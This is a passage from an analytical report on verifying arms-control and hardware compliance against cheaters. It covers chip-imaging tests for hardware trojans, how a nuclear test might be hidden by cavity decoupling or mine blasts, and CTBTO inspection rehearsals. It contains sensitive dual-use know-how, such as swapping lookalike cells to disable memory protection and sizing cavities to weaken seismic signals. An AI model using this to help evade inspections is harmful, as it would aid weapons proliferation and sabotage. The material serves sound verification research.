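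All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. With only six attempts, the true probability of detecting such a change could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. Puschner and colleagues expected better microscopes and algorithms to help, and suggested working in a clean room. They released their images and software so that others could try to find the changes.

### Cells that look the same

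Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used those images to test whether the problem lay in the pictures or the chips. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise and recorded the positions of the vias. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, because a cheater could swap these without disturbing their neighbours.

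Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart. But three of the four generations had at least one pair with identical via patterns, and the 28 nm chip had five such pairs. Nearly all these pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it. A better microscope of the same kind would not help distinguish them, because the vias are in the same places.

The new method also performed better on the 2023 test, with one large exception:

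| Generation | Replaced cells missed, 2023 method | Missed, 2026 method | False alarms, 2023 method | False alarms, 2026 method | Pairs with identical vias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 0 | 136 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0 | 6 | over 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 0 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 0 | 343 | 91 | 5 |

On the 65 nm chip, the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias. The 2023 method handles such blemishes better, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two together.

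The 2026 method found all 24 replaced cells, but the same paper shows that it would miss some replacements. The red team in 2023 had replaced cells at random, whereas an adaptive attacker would search the cell library for a pair that the microscope cannot tell apart. The perfect score therefore measures detection of random replacements, and the probability of detecting an adaptive attacker's replacements could be close to zero.

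Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of Ibex, an open-source processor, to show that such exchanges could do real damage. Exchanging three cells in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, disabled the check that stops ordinary programs from reaching protected memory. The researchers did not manufacture the altered chips. The trojan has no trigger, so anyone who tested the memory protection would discover it. Adding a trigger to hide it would require more changes, which would give an inspector more to find.

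The remedy is to design chips without lookalike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from their 28 nm design, the chip's area, timing and power consumption each got worse by less than 0.05 per cent. A cheating factory could still insert the barred cells, but they would no longer resemble any cell in the design. Governments that commission a chip for a treaty could easily impose this rule. It would be harder to impose on chips that already exist, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that lookalike cells will be more common in newer generations, which include the processors in AI data centres.

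Imaging would still miss some changes. A factory can alter how a transistor behaves without changing its shape by changing its doping, the traces of other elements added to the silicon. Special microscope techniques can reveal doping, but using them across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. Images of the lowest layer also don't show the wiring above it. And if the host wrote a switch into the original design, comparing the chip with that design won't reveal it, because the two will match.

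Imaging also destroys the chip, so inspectors can never image the one they use. They have to test randomly selected copies instead, which doesn't help if every copy contains the same substitution and imaging can't detect it.

### Leaving no room for a trojan

Because inspection gets harder as features shrink, some designers try to prevent trojans from being inserted. An added circuit needs empty space and free wiring routes, and a tightly packed chip has little of either. Knechtel and colleagues tested this defence in a contest that lasted several months, using an academic model of a 7 nm process. Four blue teams with 23 designers spent about 3,240 hours packing the layouts of six encryption circuits. A red team of three spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert 36 trojans that would leak secrets, cause errors or waste power.

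The organisers told the red team which parts of each circuit held sensitive data, something a well-informed factory might know. They also set restrictions that no real attacker would accept. The team had to work automatically, with no repairs by hand, and could not improve its methods during the contest, partly because the organisers did not want to demotivate the blue teams.

The red team could force every trojan into every layout, but the result usually broke a timing or manufacturing rule, so a factory might have been unable to make a working chip. Against the three best blue teams, only 1 of 108 attempts broke no rules. After the contest, the red team improved its automatic methods and tried again on the same layouts, and 18 of the 108 attempts broke no rules. The other 90 still broke manufacturing rules, but for two of the three teams they averaged only seven or eight violations per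 layout, few enough for an attacker to consider fixing by hand.

The winning team's layouts withstood all 36 trojans during the contest, but the improved methods succeeded in inserting nine, more than in either of the other two teams' layouts. Knechtel and colleagues conclude that the winning defence was not robust against more advanced attacks, though a buyer who relied on the contest's ranking would have chosen it.

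## Calculating and measuring how a nuclear test could be hidden

The red team in the chip contest could attack a layout, look at the result and try again. Researchers who study how a state might hide a nuclear test cannot rehearse one that way, so they rely mainly on calculation. They take the cheater's side, work out what signals a concealed explosion would produce, and compare these with what the monitors can detect. They then check the physics with field measurements, mostly using chemical explosives.

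The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of stations called the International Monitoring System. Explosions in the air or the sea are fairly easy to detect, so a cheater would probably test underground, where seismic waves are the main evidence. The monitoring system already operates, but the treaty is not in force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so.

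### The big hole

Evasion studies influenced the test ban talks almost from the start, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. In August 1958, Soviet and Western experts meeting in Geneva recommended a network of more than 160 monitoring posts on land. They expected it to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, so that nobody would mistake them for tests. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) They had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. Critics, including the weapons physicist Edward Teller, complained that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion.

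Early in 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. A 300-kiloton bomb could then look like a one-kiloton bomb. An American government panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely.

The Soviet delegation was outraged, and asked why a country that was serious about an agreement would spend time and money on ways around it. When Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe formally presented the theory later that year, the Russians seemed stunned, Bethe recalled, that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. They eventually accepted the theory as valid, but said nobody had proved it would work in practice.

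In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts estimated was equivalent to a yield of about 20 kilotons. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests, partly because governments thought seismologists could not monitor them well enough. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

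Latter's cavity was only one reason for the pessimism. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, testified in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear the true number was about zero. Overestimating the cheater helped to prevent a comprehensive ban, though it can seem like the cautious choice.

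### What the cavity does

A nuclear explosion packed tightly into rock melts and crushes its surroundings and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure, and the wall flexes and springs back, so the seismic waves are weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling. The decoupling factor is the real yield divided by the yield estimated from the seismic signal. Once the cavity is large enough for all the surrounding rock to spring back, making it larger does not increase the factor further.

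Project Cowboy, a series of American chemical explosions in salt (sources date it anywhere from 1959 to 1961), generally supported Latter's theory but gave a decoupling factor below 300. The best nuclear evidence comes from Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton explosion that the United States set off in 1966 in a Mississippi salt dome, inside a cavity left by the earlier 5.3-kiloton Salmon explosion. The US National Research Council's 2012 report *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* puts the decoupling factor at about 72, so the 380-ton explosion produced the signal of a 5-ton one. A calculation just before the test had predicted a factor of about 125.

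The Soviet Union tried a much larger explosion in 1976, at Azgir in what is now Kazakhstan. It used a salt cavity 74 metres across, which a 64-kiloton explosion had created in 1971. The 1971 explosion had a magnitude of 6.06 and the 1976 explosion had a magnitude of 4.06. A difference of two magnitude units corresponds to a hundredfold difference in apparent yield, so the 1976 explosion looked like one of 0.64 kilotons. Its real yield was 8 to 10 kilotons, which gives a decoupling factor of only 12 to 15.

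The cavity was too small to decouple the bomb fully. An explosion in salt leaves a cavity that can fully decouple only a bomb 14 to 20 times smaller than the one that made it, or about 3 to 5 kilotons in this case. But the cavity's size does not explain why the computer models were wrong. Even after modellers had adjusted them to match Sterling, the models predicted a decoupling factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir. A cheater who had trusted them would have expected a signal about four times weaker than the real one.

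The sources disagree on whether anyone outside the Soviet Union noticed the explosion. Kitov (2026) writes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation* that the cavity hid it from foreign seismologists. The National Research Council reports that many stations in Europe and Asia, and some as far away as Canada, recorded it well, and that news reports at the time identified it as a decoupled test. The Council's account is more convincing because it includes a magnitude and measurements from distant stations.

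Two explosions in salt provide little data for any prediction. Nobody has tried a decoupled nuclear explosion in hard rock, which is much more common than salt. Chemical explosions in hard rock, none larger than about 10 tons, have given decoupling factors of 20 to 40.

### From yield to magnitude

A formula in the same report makes it possible to compare a hidden test with the monitors' abilities. In geologically stable regions, an explosion of Y kilotons with a decoupling factor of D has a magnitude of about

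4.45 + log₁₀(Y / D)

With no cavity, D is 1, so a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45. When D is 70, the magnitude falls by log₁₀ 70, or 1.85, to 2.60.

| Yield | Magnitude with no cavity | In a salt cavity (factor 70) | In a hard rock cavity (factor 20 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kilotons | 3.45 | 1.60 | 1.85 to 2.15 |
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 2.60 | 2.85 to 3.15 |
| 10 kilotons | 5.45 | 3.60 | 3.85 to 4.15 |

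The bottom row is theoretical, since nobody has achieved factors that high with a bomb of that size.

The National Research Council estimated that, in Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, the treaty's monitoring system would detect 90 per cent of events at magnitude 3.4 and 10 per cent at magnitude 3.0. Stations within about 1,600 kilometres of an event detect 90 per cent at magnitude 2.8 and 10 per cent at 2.2. The more distant stations would therefore probably miss a fully decoupled one-kiloton explosion in salt. The nearer stations would have about a two in three chance of detecting it, if their detection probability rises smoothly between those two magnitudes.

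These figures are for detection by the networks of 2010, and detecting an event is easier than identifying it. CTBTO (2026) says its system can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes or more. By the formula, 500 tonnes without a cavity corresponds to magnitude 4.15. Kitov estimates that the CTBTO's reviewed list of seismic events is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0 in the part of Asia that includes China's test site at Lop Nor. A cheater who did not mind being detected, as long as nobody could prove what had happened, could therefore set off a larger explosion.

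Nearby stations can also record fast vibrations, which fade over long distances. Decoupling weakens these much less than the slow vibrations in a seismic signal. For a one-kiloton explosion, it reduces the signal by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies, 30 at about 15 vibrations a second, and 10 at about 25. When Latter developed his theory, seismologists recorded only a narrow range of frequencies.

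A test at a monitor's 90 per cent detection threshold has only a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection, and a cheater would want much better odds. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, a state would have to cut the yield by about a factor of three. Developing a weapon also usually takes several tests. If each test has a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, the chance that two both escape is 81 per cent, and the chance that three all escape is 73 per cent.

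A second test at the same place may escape detection for the same reason as the first, as with the five fake warheads that exploit one blind spot. The cheater's chances would then be better than 73 per cent. But explosions at the same place produce similar signals, so an analyst who found one could use it to search old recordings for the others.

### Hiding behind mine blasts and earthquakes

A cheater could also let the monitors detect the explosion and hope that they mistake it for something else, such as a mining blast. American mines alone set off about 30 blasts a day of more than 50 tons, and several a month of around a kiloton.

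Mining companies want to break rock without shaking the ground, so they divide a large blast into many small charges, usually under 100 kilograms each, and fire them in sequence. The biggest sequences last tens of seconds. Dividing the blast this way typically makes the seismic signal 30 to 100 times weaker than that of a single explosion of the same total size. A nuclear bomb releases all its energy almost at once, so its signal stands out as a sharp pulse among the weaker ones from the mining charges.

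Researchers estimate how large a bomb could hide in such a sequence by adding recordings of single explosions to recordings of mine blasts and trying to separate them. A 1993 study of this kind, which the National Research Council relies on, concluded that the bomb must make up no more than 10 per cent of the total explosion to stay hidden. The largest routine mine blasts look like single explosions of about 200 to 600 tons, so they could hide a bomb of up to about 20 to 60 tons. Elsewhere the council's report gives a looser limit of a few hundred tons or less, so the figure is uncertain.

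Mines that produce strong signals are also among the places seismologists know best. They can compare each new signal with hundreds of earlier ones from the same pit. They can also check it against sound waves in the air, because a surface blast is much louder than a deep explosion. A state could combine the two methods by putting a decoupled bomb beneath a mine, but it would then face all the difficulties of building a cavity in a place that already attracts attention.

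Some experts have claimed that the Soviet Union hid nuclear explosions in mines, one on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and one in Ukraine in 1979. The National Research Council replies that stations recorded both. Forty-seven stations picked up the first, which had a yield of 2.1 kilotons and was clearly not decoupled. The second, of 0.3 kilotons, is a weaker example, because a recording is useful only if somebody recognises what it shows. The seismic array in Norway recorded the signal in 1979, but the published analysis that the council's report cites appeared in 1993, a year after *The New York Times* reported the explosion.

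Earthquakes make worse cover because nobody can predict them. A cheater would have to put the bomb in place, perhaps wait years for a large earthquake nearby, and then detonate it within a very short time. Even then, analysts could separate the two signals. A small explosion produces relatively more fast vibrations than a large earthquake, so filtering out the slow ones can reveal the explosion. Groups of seismometers can also distinguish waves that arrive from different directions or at different speeds.

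About 40 years before the 2012 report, someone proposed firing a series of explosions to imitate an earthquake. Seismologists then identified explosions by comparing waves of only two periods, about 1 and 20 seconds, and a carefully timed series might have reproduced an earthquake's ratio between them. Modern instruments record a wide range of periods, which the series would not match. Mine collapses can also look like explosions at first, but the surrounding rock moves inward instead of outward, so the first movements at the seismometer are reversed.

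### Every step at once

The National Research Council lists many conditions a cheater must meet besides producing a weak seismic signal, and a secret test fails if the cheater does not meet every one.

The state first has to dig the cavity without revealing its purpose. Fully decoupling one kiloton in salt takes a spherical cavity about 25 metres in radius, or some 65,000 cubic metres. Miners usually make such cavities by dissolving the salt, which would take about seven times that volume of fresh water and leave a great deal of brine to dispose of. In hard rock, the state would have to hide the rubble instead. Satellites may detect the equipment or the ground sinking. The cavity may also fail. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to make 15 gas-storage cavities near Astrakhan, and most or all of them closed up within a few years.

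A hidden test must also keep its radioactive gas underground. An ordinary underground explosion melts the rock around it, which helps to seal the gas in. A decoupled explosion does not melt the rock, so in hard rock, xenon and other gases can escape through existing cracks. Kitov thinks a state could hide an explosion of about one kiloton from seismometers in a cavity 20 metres in radius, but expects escaping gas to reveal a test in hard rock.

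The designers also have to predict the yield, although uncertainty about the yield is a common reason for testing. If the bomb is more powerful than expected, the cavity will be too small and the decoupling factor will fall steeply. Everyone involved, from the miners to the physicists who use the results, must keep quiet, and the site must be clean before any inspectors arrive.

Suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of success at each of five steps: digging unseen, containing the gas, predicting the yield, avoiding detection by seismometers and keeping everyone quiet. Its chance of succeeding at all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. At 80 per cent per step, it is about 33 per cent. Few governments would accept those odds if exposure meant sanctions or led a rival to resume testing.

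But an analyst can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. If a plan has thirty steps and each has a 95 per cent chance of success, the overall chance is only 21 per cent. That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but a state with good engineers and strict secrecy is likely to do well at most of them. A foreign government may also see a sign of the test without understanding it, because salt cavities and mines are common. The list is a good guide to what monitors should look for, but it is a poor basis for calculating the probability of success.

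### The National Academies and their critics

A 2002 report from the National Academies concluded that nobody could confidently hide a test larger than one or two kilotons. The 2012 report found mine masking less credible than before and almost nothing new about decoupling, while detection had improved considerably. It concluded that these methods were credible only "below a few kilotons worldwide" and for at most a few hundred tons at well-monitored locations. In Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, a cheater would have to stay under one kiloton to keep the chance of detection at or below 10 per cent. Russia and China were the states most able to hide tests, but the committee did not think that hidden tests by either would require the United States to resume testing.

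Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories and a formal reviewer of the 2012 report, gave the main dissent in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012), a discussion published by the Heritage Foundation. He objected that the report paid too much attention to known test sites, because a cheater with a large territory would choose a remote area far from American monitoring equipment. US intelligence agencies expected the same. His criticism is fair for the lowest thresholds, such as the 5 to 15 tons for Russia's Arctic test site, but weaker for the one-kiloton limit, which applies to whole continents.

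Robinson's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that even tests too small to detect might help a state check that its weapons still work. A United States that kept strictly to zero would then be at "an intolerable disadvantage". The National Research Council agreed that remote monitors could not detect the smallest tests and that such tests might help Russia maintain its arsenal, but it found no significant advantage in testing below one ton. Because the disagreement is about the military value of small explosions, better seismometers will not settle it unless they can detect every militarily useful test.

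The report may also underrate a cheater by assuming too much caution. Its one-kiloton limit applies to a state that will accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of detection. The committee noted that a state might take a bigger risk if it needed only one test, for instance to confirm a repair to a warhead. The report also covers only scenarios that somebody has thought of and published, and the Geneva experts had no reason to worry about cavities until Latter's work.

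### The allegation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament, where he also said that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). KION, an American broadcaster, quotes him as saying that China had used decoupling to hide its activities. China called the allegation "entirely unfounded" (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*).

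The CTBTO first replied that its system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test that day. On 17 February it added that the system had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level. The CTBTO could not determine their cause from those data alone. National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* reports that another American official, Yeaw, put the magnitude at 2.75 and said the signal did not look like mining or an earthquake.

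The formula shows that magnitude alone does little to establish the yield of a possible test. Without a cavity, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 20 tons. The Lop Nor site has no thick salt, so a cavity there would be in hard rock, where a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 would put the yield at 400 to 800 tons. That fits the American claim about tests of hundreds of tons, but a decoupling factor can make almost any small signal fit a much larger bomb. Both a decoupled test and an ordinary small event would produce a weak signal.

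Other evidence has not settled the question either. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no indicators of a test on that date. This counts against the allegation only to the extent that satellite images would have shown preparations for a test meant to be hidden. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published eleven days after DiNanno's speech, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim.

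Kitov re-examined the CTBTO's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020, using signals from known events in the region as templates. A computer compares each template with the continuous recording and picks out signals with a similar shape, which can reveal events about ten times weaker than those ordinary processing finds. The search found 30 events over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most came from places with a history of seismic activity, and their timing suggested mining and other industry. No analyst had reviewed these automatic results. The method also works best when a new event is close to an old one, so it may miss a test at a place with no earlier events.

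If the treaty were in force, its members could request an on-site inspection. For now, the United States is trying to learn more about the signals from decoupled explosions. On 30 September 2026, its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment on detecting them. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the aim as helping to detect the kind of test that China is alleged to have conducted. An earlier Nevada experiment also used radioactive tracers (NNSA, 2023).

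The National Academies recommended this kind of research in 2012, and new measurements are more useful than further calculations based on Sterling and Azgir. But a chemical explosive releases its energy less densely than a nuclear bomb does, so the decoupling factor may not apply to a nuclear test. Knowing when and where to look also makes a weak signal much easier to find. The NNSA could learn more about the detection probability by repeating the experiment and withholding the dates and locations from the analysts who search the recordings.

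## Full-scale rehearsals of test ban inspections

If the test ban treaty were in force, an accusation like the one against China could lead to an on-site inspection. Inspectors would search the suspected area for evidence that distant seismometers cannot provide, such as radioactive gas in the soil. The CTBTO has organised three full-scale rehearsals, called integrated field exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026.

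### What the treaty would allow

Any member state could request an inspection, using data from the treaty's monitoring system, its own technical intelligence, or both. Under the treaty text published by CTBTO (2023), the Executive Council has 96 hours to decide. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour, so an accused state escapes inspection if 22 vote no or abstain. If the council approves, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and start work within another three days.

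The deadlines are short because some of the best evidence disappears quickly, so any delay helps a guilty host. Xenon-133, a gas that nuclear explosions produce, has a half-life of 5.24 days. If a state requests an inspection on the day of the explosion, about 30 per cent of the xenon-133 will be left nine days later, when the inspectors must begin. By the end of the first phase, up to 29 days after the request, only 2 per cent will be left. More than half of another gas, argon-37, will remain, because its half-life is 35 days. Aftershocks from the collapsing cavity also die away.

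The inspection area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, according to CTBTO's *Testing the CTBT Final Verification Measure* (2023). For the first 25 days after approval, inspectors may take photographs, measure radiation, collect samples and listen for aftershocks. They then send the council a progress report, and the inspection continues unless a majority votes to stop it. If it continues, inspectors may also look for cavities and buried objects, using ground-penetrating radar, seismic surveys, and magnetic, gravity and electrical measurements. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate majority vote. An inspection can last 60 days, and the council can add another 70.

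The host's right to managed access limits what inspectors can do. The host can restrict radiation measurements to what is relevant, and declare restricted-access sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. Inspectors may work right up to the boundary of such a site. They can ask to enter if they show that they cannot do their work from outside, but the host makes the final decision. Fifty square kilometres is only 5 per cent of the largest permitted inspection area, but a cheating host knows where the evidence is and can close that part. The limit on each site's size helps the inspectors, because no point in a square site of 4 square kilometres is more than a kilometre from the boundary. The inspectors must also report how much access they received, and the member states judge whether the host broke the treaty.

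### Arcania, 2008

In the first exercise, a magnitude 4.05 seismic event shook the fictional state of Arcania, and its rival Fiducia suspected a nuclear test. Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections* describes how 40 inspectors searched a 25-by-40-kilometre area at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The control team had placed about a dozen clues there, including trucks beside a borehole where nobody was building anything, a scraped patch of ground, a new concrete platform over another borehole, and an orange trailer and tent with no obvious purpose.

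The inspectors found most of the clues but could not tell whether the clues formed a pattern. In their progress report, the inspectors therefore refused to rule out parts of the area, which annoyed the Arcanian officials.

Arcania had closed one area from the start, saying it was clearing unexploded ammunition. On 15 September it let the inspectors in, but declared a two-by-two-kilometre restricted site and limited their movements outside it. The inspection leader, Wang Jun, accepted the restricted site but argued that the treaty did not allow the extra limits. John Walker, a British expert who led the Arcanian team, replied "Take it or leave it!" Wang announced that the inspectors would pack up the next day. After a teleconference with the fictional head of the CTBTO, Wang proposed flying over the site with gamma-ray detectors, and Walker agreed. Near the end, Walker let Wang look at the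 orange trailer only from a distance.

Arcania had been preparing a nuclear test when an earthquake set off the alarm. The treaty does not ban preparations, and Wang called the scenario "very dubious" because the inspectors were told to look for signs of an explosion. Walker answered that a real inspection might also find nothing, and that false leads were a legitimate part of the test. Walker's argument seems stronger, since an exercise can reveal false alarms only if the host has not broken the treaty. The inspectors correctly reported no proof of an explosion.

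Wang also said that the team would have found any relevant radioactive material had it been there. The exercise provides little support for this. The Kazakh hosts did not allow soil samples, and the inspectors could collect air samples but not analyse them, so the control team made up the results. The radiation surveys did agree with measurements from just before the exercise. The seismic network had a better, unplanned test. It located several small explosions, equivalent to only kilograms of dynamite, that local people had apparently set off at the edge of the area.

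### Maridia, 2014

The organisers of the Jordan exercise provided more physical evidence. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) gives an observer's account. Experts from seven countries, several with long experience of nuclear testing, wrote the scenario, and only the control team knew it in advance. They considered 150 possible locations for the supposed explosion. They set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals, and injected radioactive gases into some of the inspectors' samples before the laboratory analysed them.

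The scenario began with a magnitude 4 event and a release of xenon-133 from the fictional state of Maridia. Its neighbour Alluvia requested an inspection. The inspectors identified 29 areas of interest from helicopters and on the ground, and within ten days they were focusing on two. In one, a short dirt road with newly laid stones ended at a locked door in a hillside. The other was an old quarry, where they saw cracked buildings, freshly ploughed land and a pipe with wires coming out of it. Satellite images showed that someone had recently improved the road.

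When Maridia noticed the inspectors' interest in the quarry, it declared a restricted site there. The inspectors wanted to bring in large machines to make holes up to about five metres deep for gas sampling. Maridia's representative said permission usually took three weeks, and delayed the machines for a few days. Maridia also said that local landowners objected to inspections. When the cap of a pipe came off in an inspector's hand, Maridia demanded an explanation and threatened to keep the team away from the site if anything similar happened.

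Maridia had an innocent explanation for each piece of evidence. It attributed the seismic event to an earthquake, the airborne xenon to a factory making medical isotopes, and the iodine-131 at the quarry to a spill during a groundwater study. Such explanations test inspectors well because earthquakes and isotope factories are common and a real cheater would probably cite them.

The laboratory found xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37 in soil gas from the quarry. The limestone there could account for the argon, but the xenon was much harder to explain. One expert told Mackby that the levels could count as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, though Maridia denied to the end that it had conducted one.

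The inspectors found the right place, but not always efficiently. Experts at the exercise said that some inspectors missed obvious signs, and that the team took too few samples and needed longer than expected to find the iodine-131. The inspectors also spent time on places where a nuclear test would have been impossible, which they could have learned by studying the data more carefully beforehand. A high-resolution camera and some radiation detectors failed, and the experts thought that staff should have tested the equipment more often while it was in storage.

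### What improved between the exercises

| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What the scenario involved | An earthquake and preparations for a test | Evidence of a nuclear explosion |
| Inspectors | 40 | 40 |
| Equipment | 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes |
| Inspection techniques used | 10 | 15 |
| Length of the inspection | 23 days | 30 days |
| Radioactive gas results | Invented by the control team | Laboratory analysis of samples with added gas |
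| Approximate cost | $7 million | $20 million |

The most important improvement was in the gas analysis, because the laboratory had to detect something real. The CTBTO also improved its communications and data systems, and held three smaller exercises in the two years before the exercise in Jordan. The United States, which had stayed out of the 2008 exercise, sent experts from its nuclear laboratories. Some participants found the second scenario more plausible than the first.

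Other weaknesses remained. Neither exercise included drilling, which the organisers of the first had ruled out because a single hole would cost several million dollars. Inspectors in both had much less time than the 130 days the treaty allows. In Kazakhstan they worked in the field on 17 days, for at most six hours a day.

Both exercises had evaluators who did not take part in the inspection. In Kazakhstan, the evaluation team included ten outside experts. CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* quotes the head of the 2014 evaluation team, also named John Walker, as saying that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and improved on the 2008 exercise. Those terms mainly concerned readiness. Mackby describes the purpose as testing whether the organisation could carry out the logistics, procedures and techniques together.

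### From Sri Lanka to Namibia

The CTBTO originally chose Sri Lanka to host the third exercise (CTBTO, *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*). Sri Lankan officials were still planning for it in January 2025, when the country's Ministry of Defence predicted more than 10 million euros in revenue (*Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise*, 2025). In November 2025, the CTBTO announced that Namibia would host instead (CTBTO, 2025). The CTBTO calls the exercise the first since 2014 (CTBTO, 2026).

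The Namibian exercise was scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that the inspectors searched about 900 square kilometres for planted sites. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, said in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that international experts wrote the scenario and placed the evidence, while other participants played the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection.

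Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) notes that the region includes the Rössing mine and soil naturally rich in uranium, which made the task harder because inspectors had to allow for a good deal of radiation unrelated to nuclear testing. But the exercise used artificial data and no explosives or nuclear material, so it was a weaker test of the instruments than the Jordan exercise, where the organisers set off explosions and added radioactive gas to samples. The Jordan organisers allowed about a year for evaluation, and on a similar timetable the findings from Namibia would arrive in late 2027.

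### A host with a script

Arcania and Maridia were more obstructive than most of the hosts in the role-played warhead inspections. They closed sites, delayed equipment and disputed the evidence, and Arcania nearly ended the inspection. Rehearsing these tactics is useful because a host can use them while claiming to follow the treaty. The exercise in Kazakhstan also exposed gaps in the rules. For example, the two sides argued over whether Arcania could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna, and nobody was sure what inspectors should do with information they collected by accident.

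In the Jordan exercise, the people playing the host state, Maridia, had not designed the deception. Only the control team knew the scenario in advance, so Maridia's players could not have chosen the site or spent months hiding the evidence. A real cheater would do both, and would be unlikely to leave wires sticking out of the ground. Maridia also had only about 25 players, many with several jobs, fewer than a real host would have.

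The control team wanted the inspectors to make progress. Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who led the group that created the event, said they had looked for the best place to test the 15 techniques. The scenario had to be realistic, but it also had to keep the inspectors motivated and let them narrow the search in a logical order. During the exercise, the control team made changes to keep the inspection within the scenario and ensure it met its objectives. In late November, Hawkins said the inspectors were more or less where they should be, which suggests that the designers had a route in mind.

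These choices make sense for a rehearsal, because if the inspectors had spent the month in the wrong valley, the organisers would have paid $20 million and tested few of the techniques used later in an inspection. A cheater, however, would choose the place where the techniques work worst.

The designers of the exercise in Jordan also decided how much gas would have leaked from the imaginary explosion, because they added the gas to the samples. The laboratory's success shows that it can find gas in a sample, but not that enough gas would reach the surface after a real test. Mackby notes that a fully contained explosion might release none, although this would be unusual.

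Both scenarios also started after the monitoring system had detected an event of about magnitude 4. By the formula used for hidden tests, this corresponds to an explosion of 350 to 400 tons with no cavity to muffle it. A state that used decoupling or masking successfully might never face an inspection, because nobody would know where to look. Both exercises also began with the inspection request already approved, so they did not test the council's vote.

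### Why two exercises cannot give a detection probability

Only the Jordan scenario contained an explosion, so the two exercises provide one trial of detection. The inspectors succeeded, but one success is very weak evidence of how often they would succeed. Even if their chance were only 5 per cent, they would still succeed in one exercise in twenty. The Kazakhstan exercise likewise provides a single trial of the false alarm rate.

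Inspectors would have to succeed in 29 exercises out of 29 to show with 95 per cent confidence that the detection probability is at least 90 per cent, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. At the cost of the Jordan exercise, 29 exercises would cost $580 million. The three exercises so far have been nine years apart on average, and at that pace the series would take about 250 years. Even then, the result would not cover an adaptive attacker who used a method outside the control teams' scenarios.

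The conditions also differed from a real inspection in ways that partly offset each other, since the planted clues made the search easier and the short time made it harder. If the inspectors in Jordan had failed, the CTBTO could reasonably have pointed out that the team had 30 days instead of 130.

Smaller trials, like those with planted fakes, could measure how well some of the steps work. For example, a control team could send the laboratory several hundred samples, some with added gas, or hide objects in different landscapes for helicopter crews to find. Such trials are cheap enough to repeat, and the people hiding the objects could try to beat the searchers without ruining a month's work for 200 people. But small trials would not reveal problems that appear only when all the steps run together, such as when the modern generators in Kazakhstan failed on the local diesel and the camp lost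 electricity.

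## Public contests to break cryptographic designs

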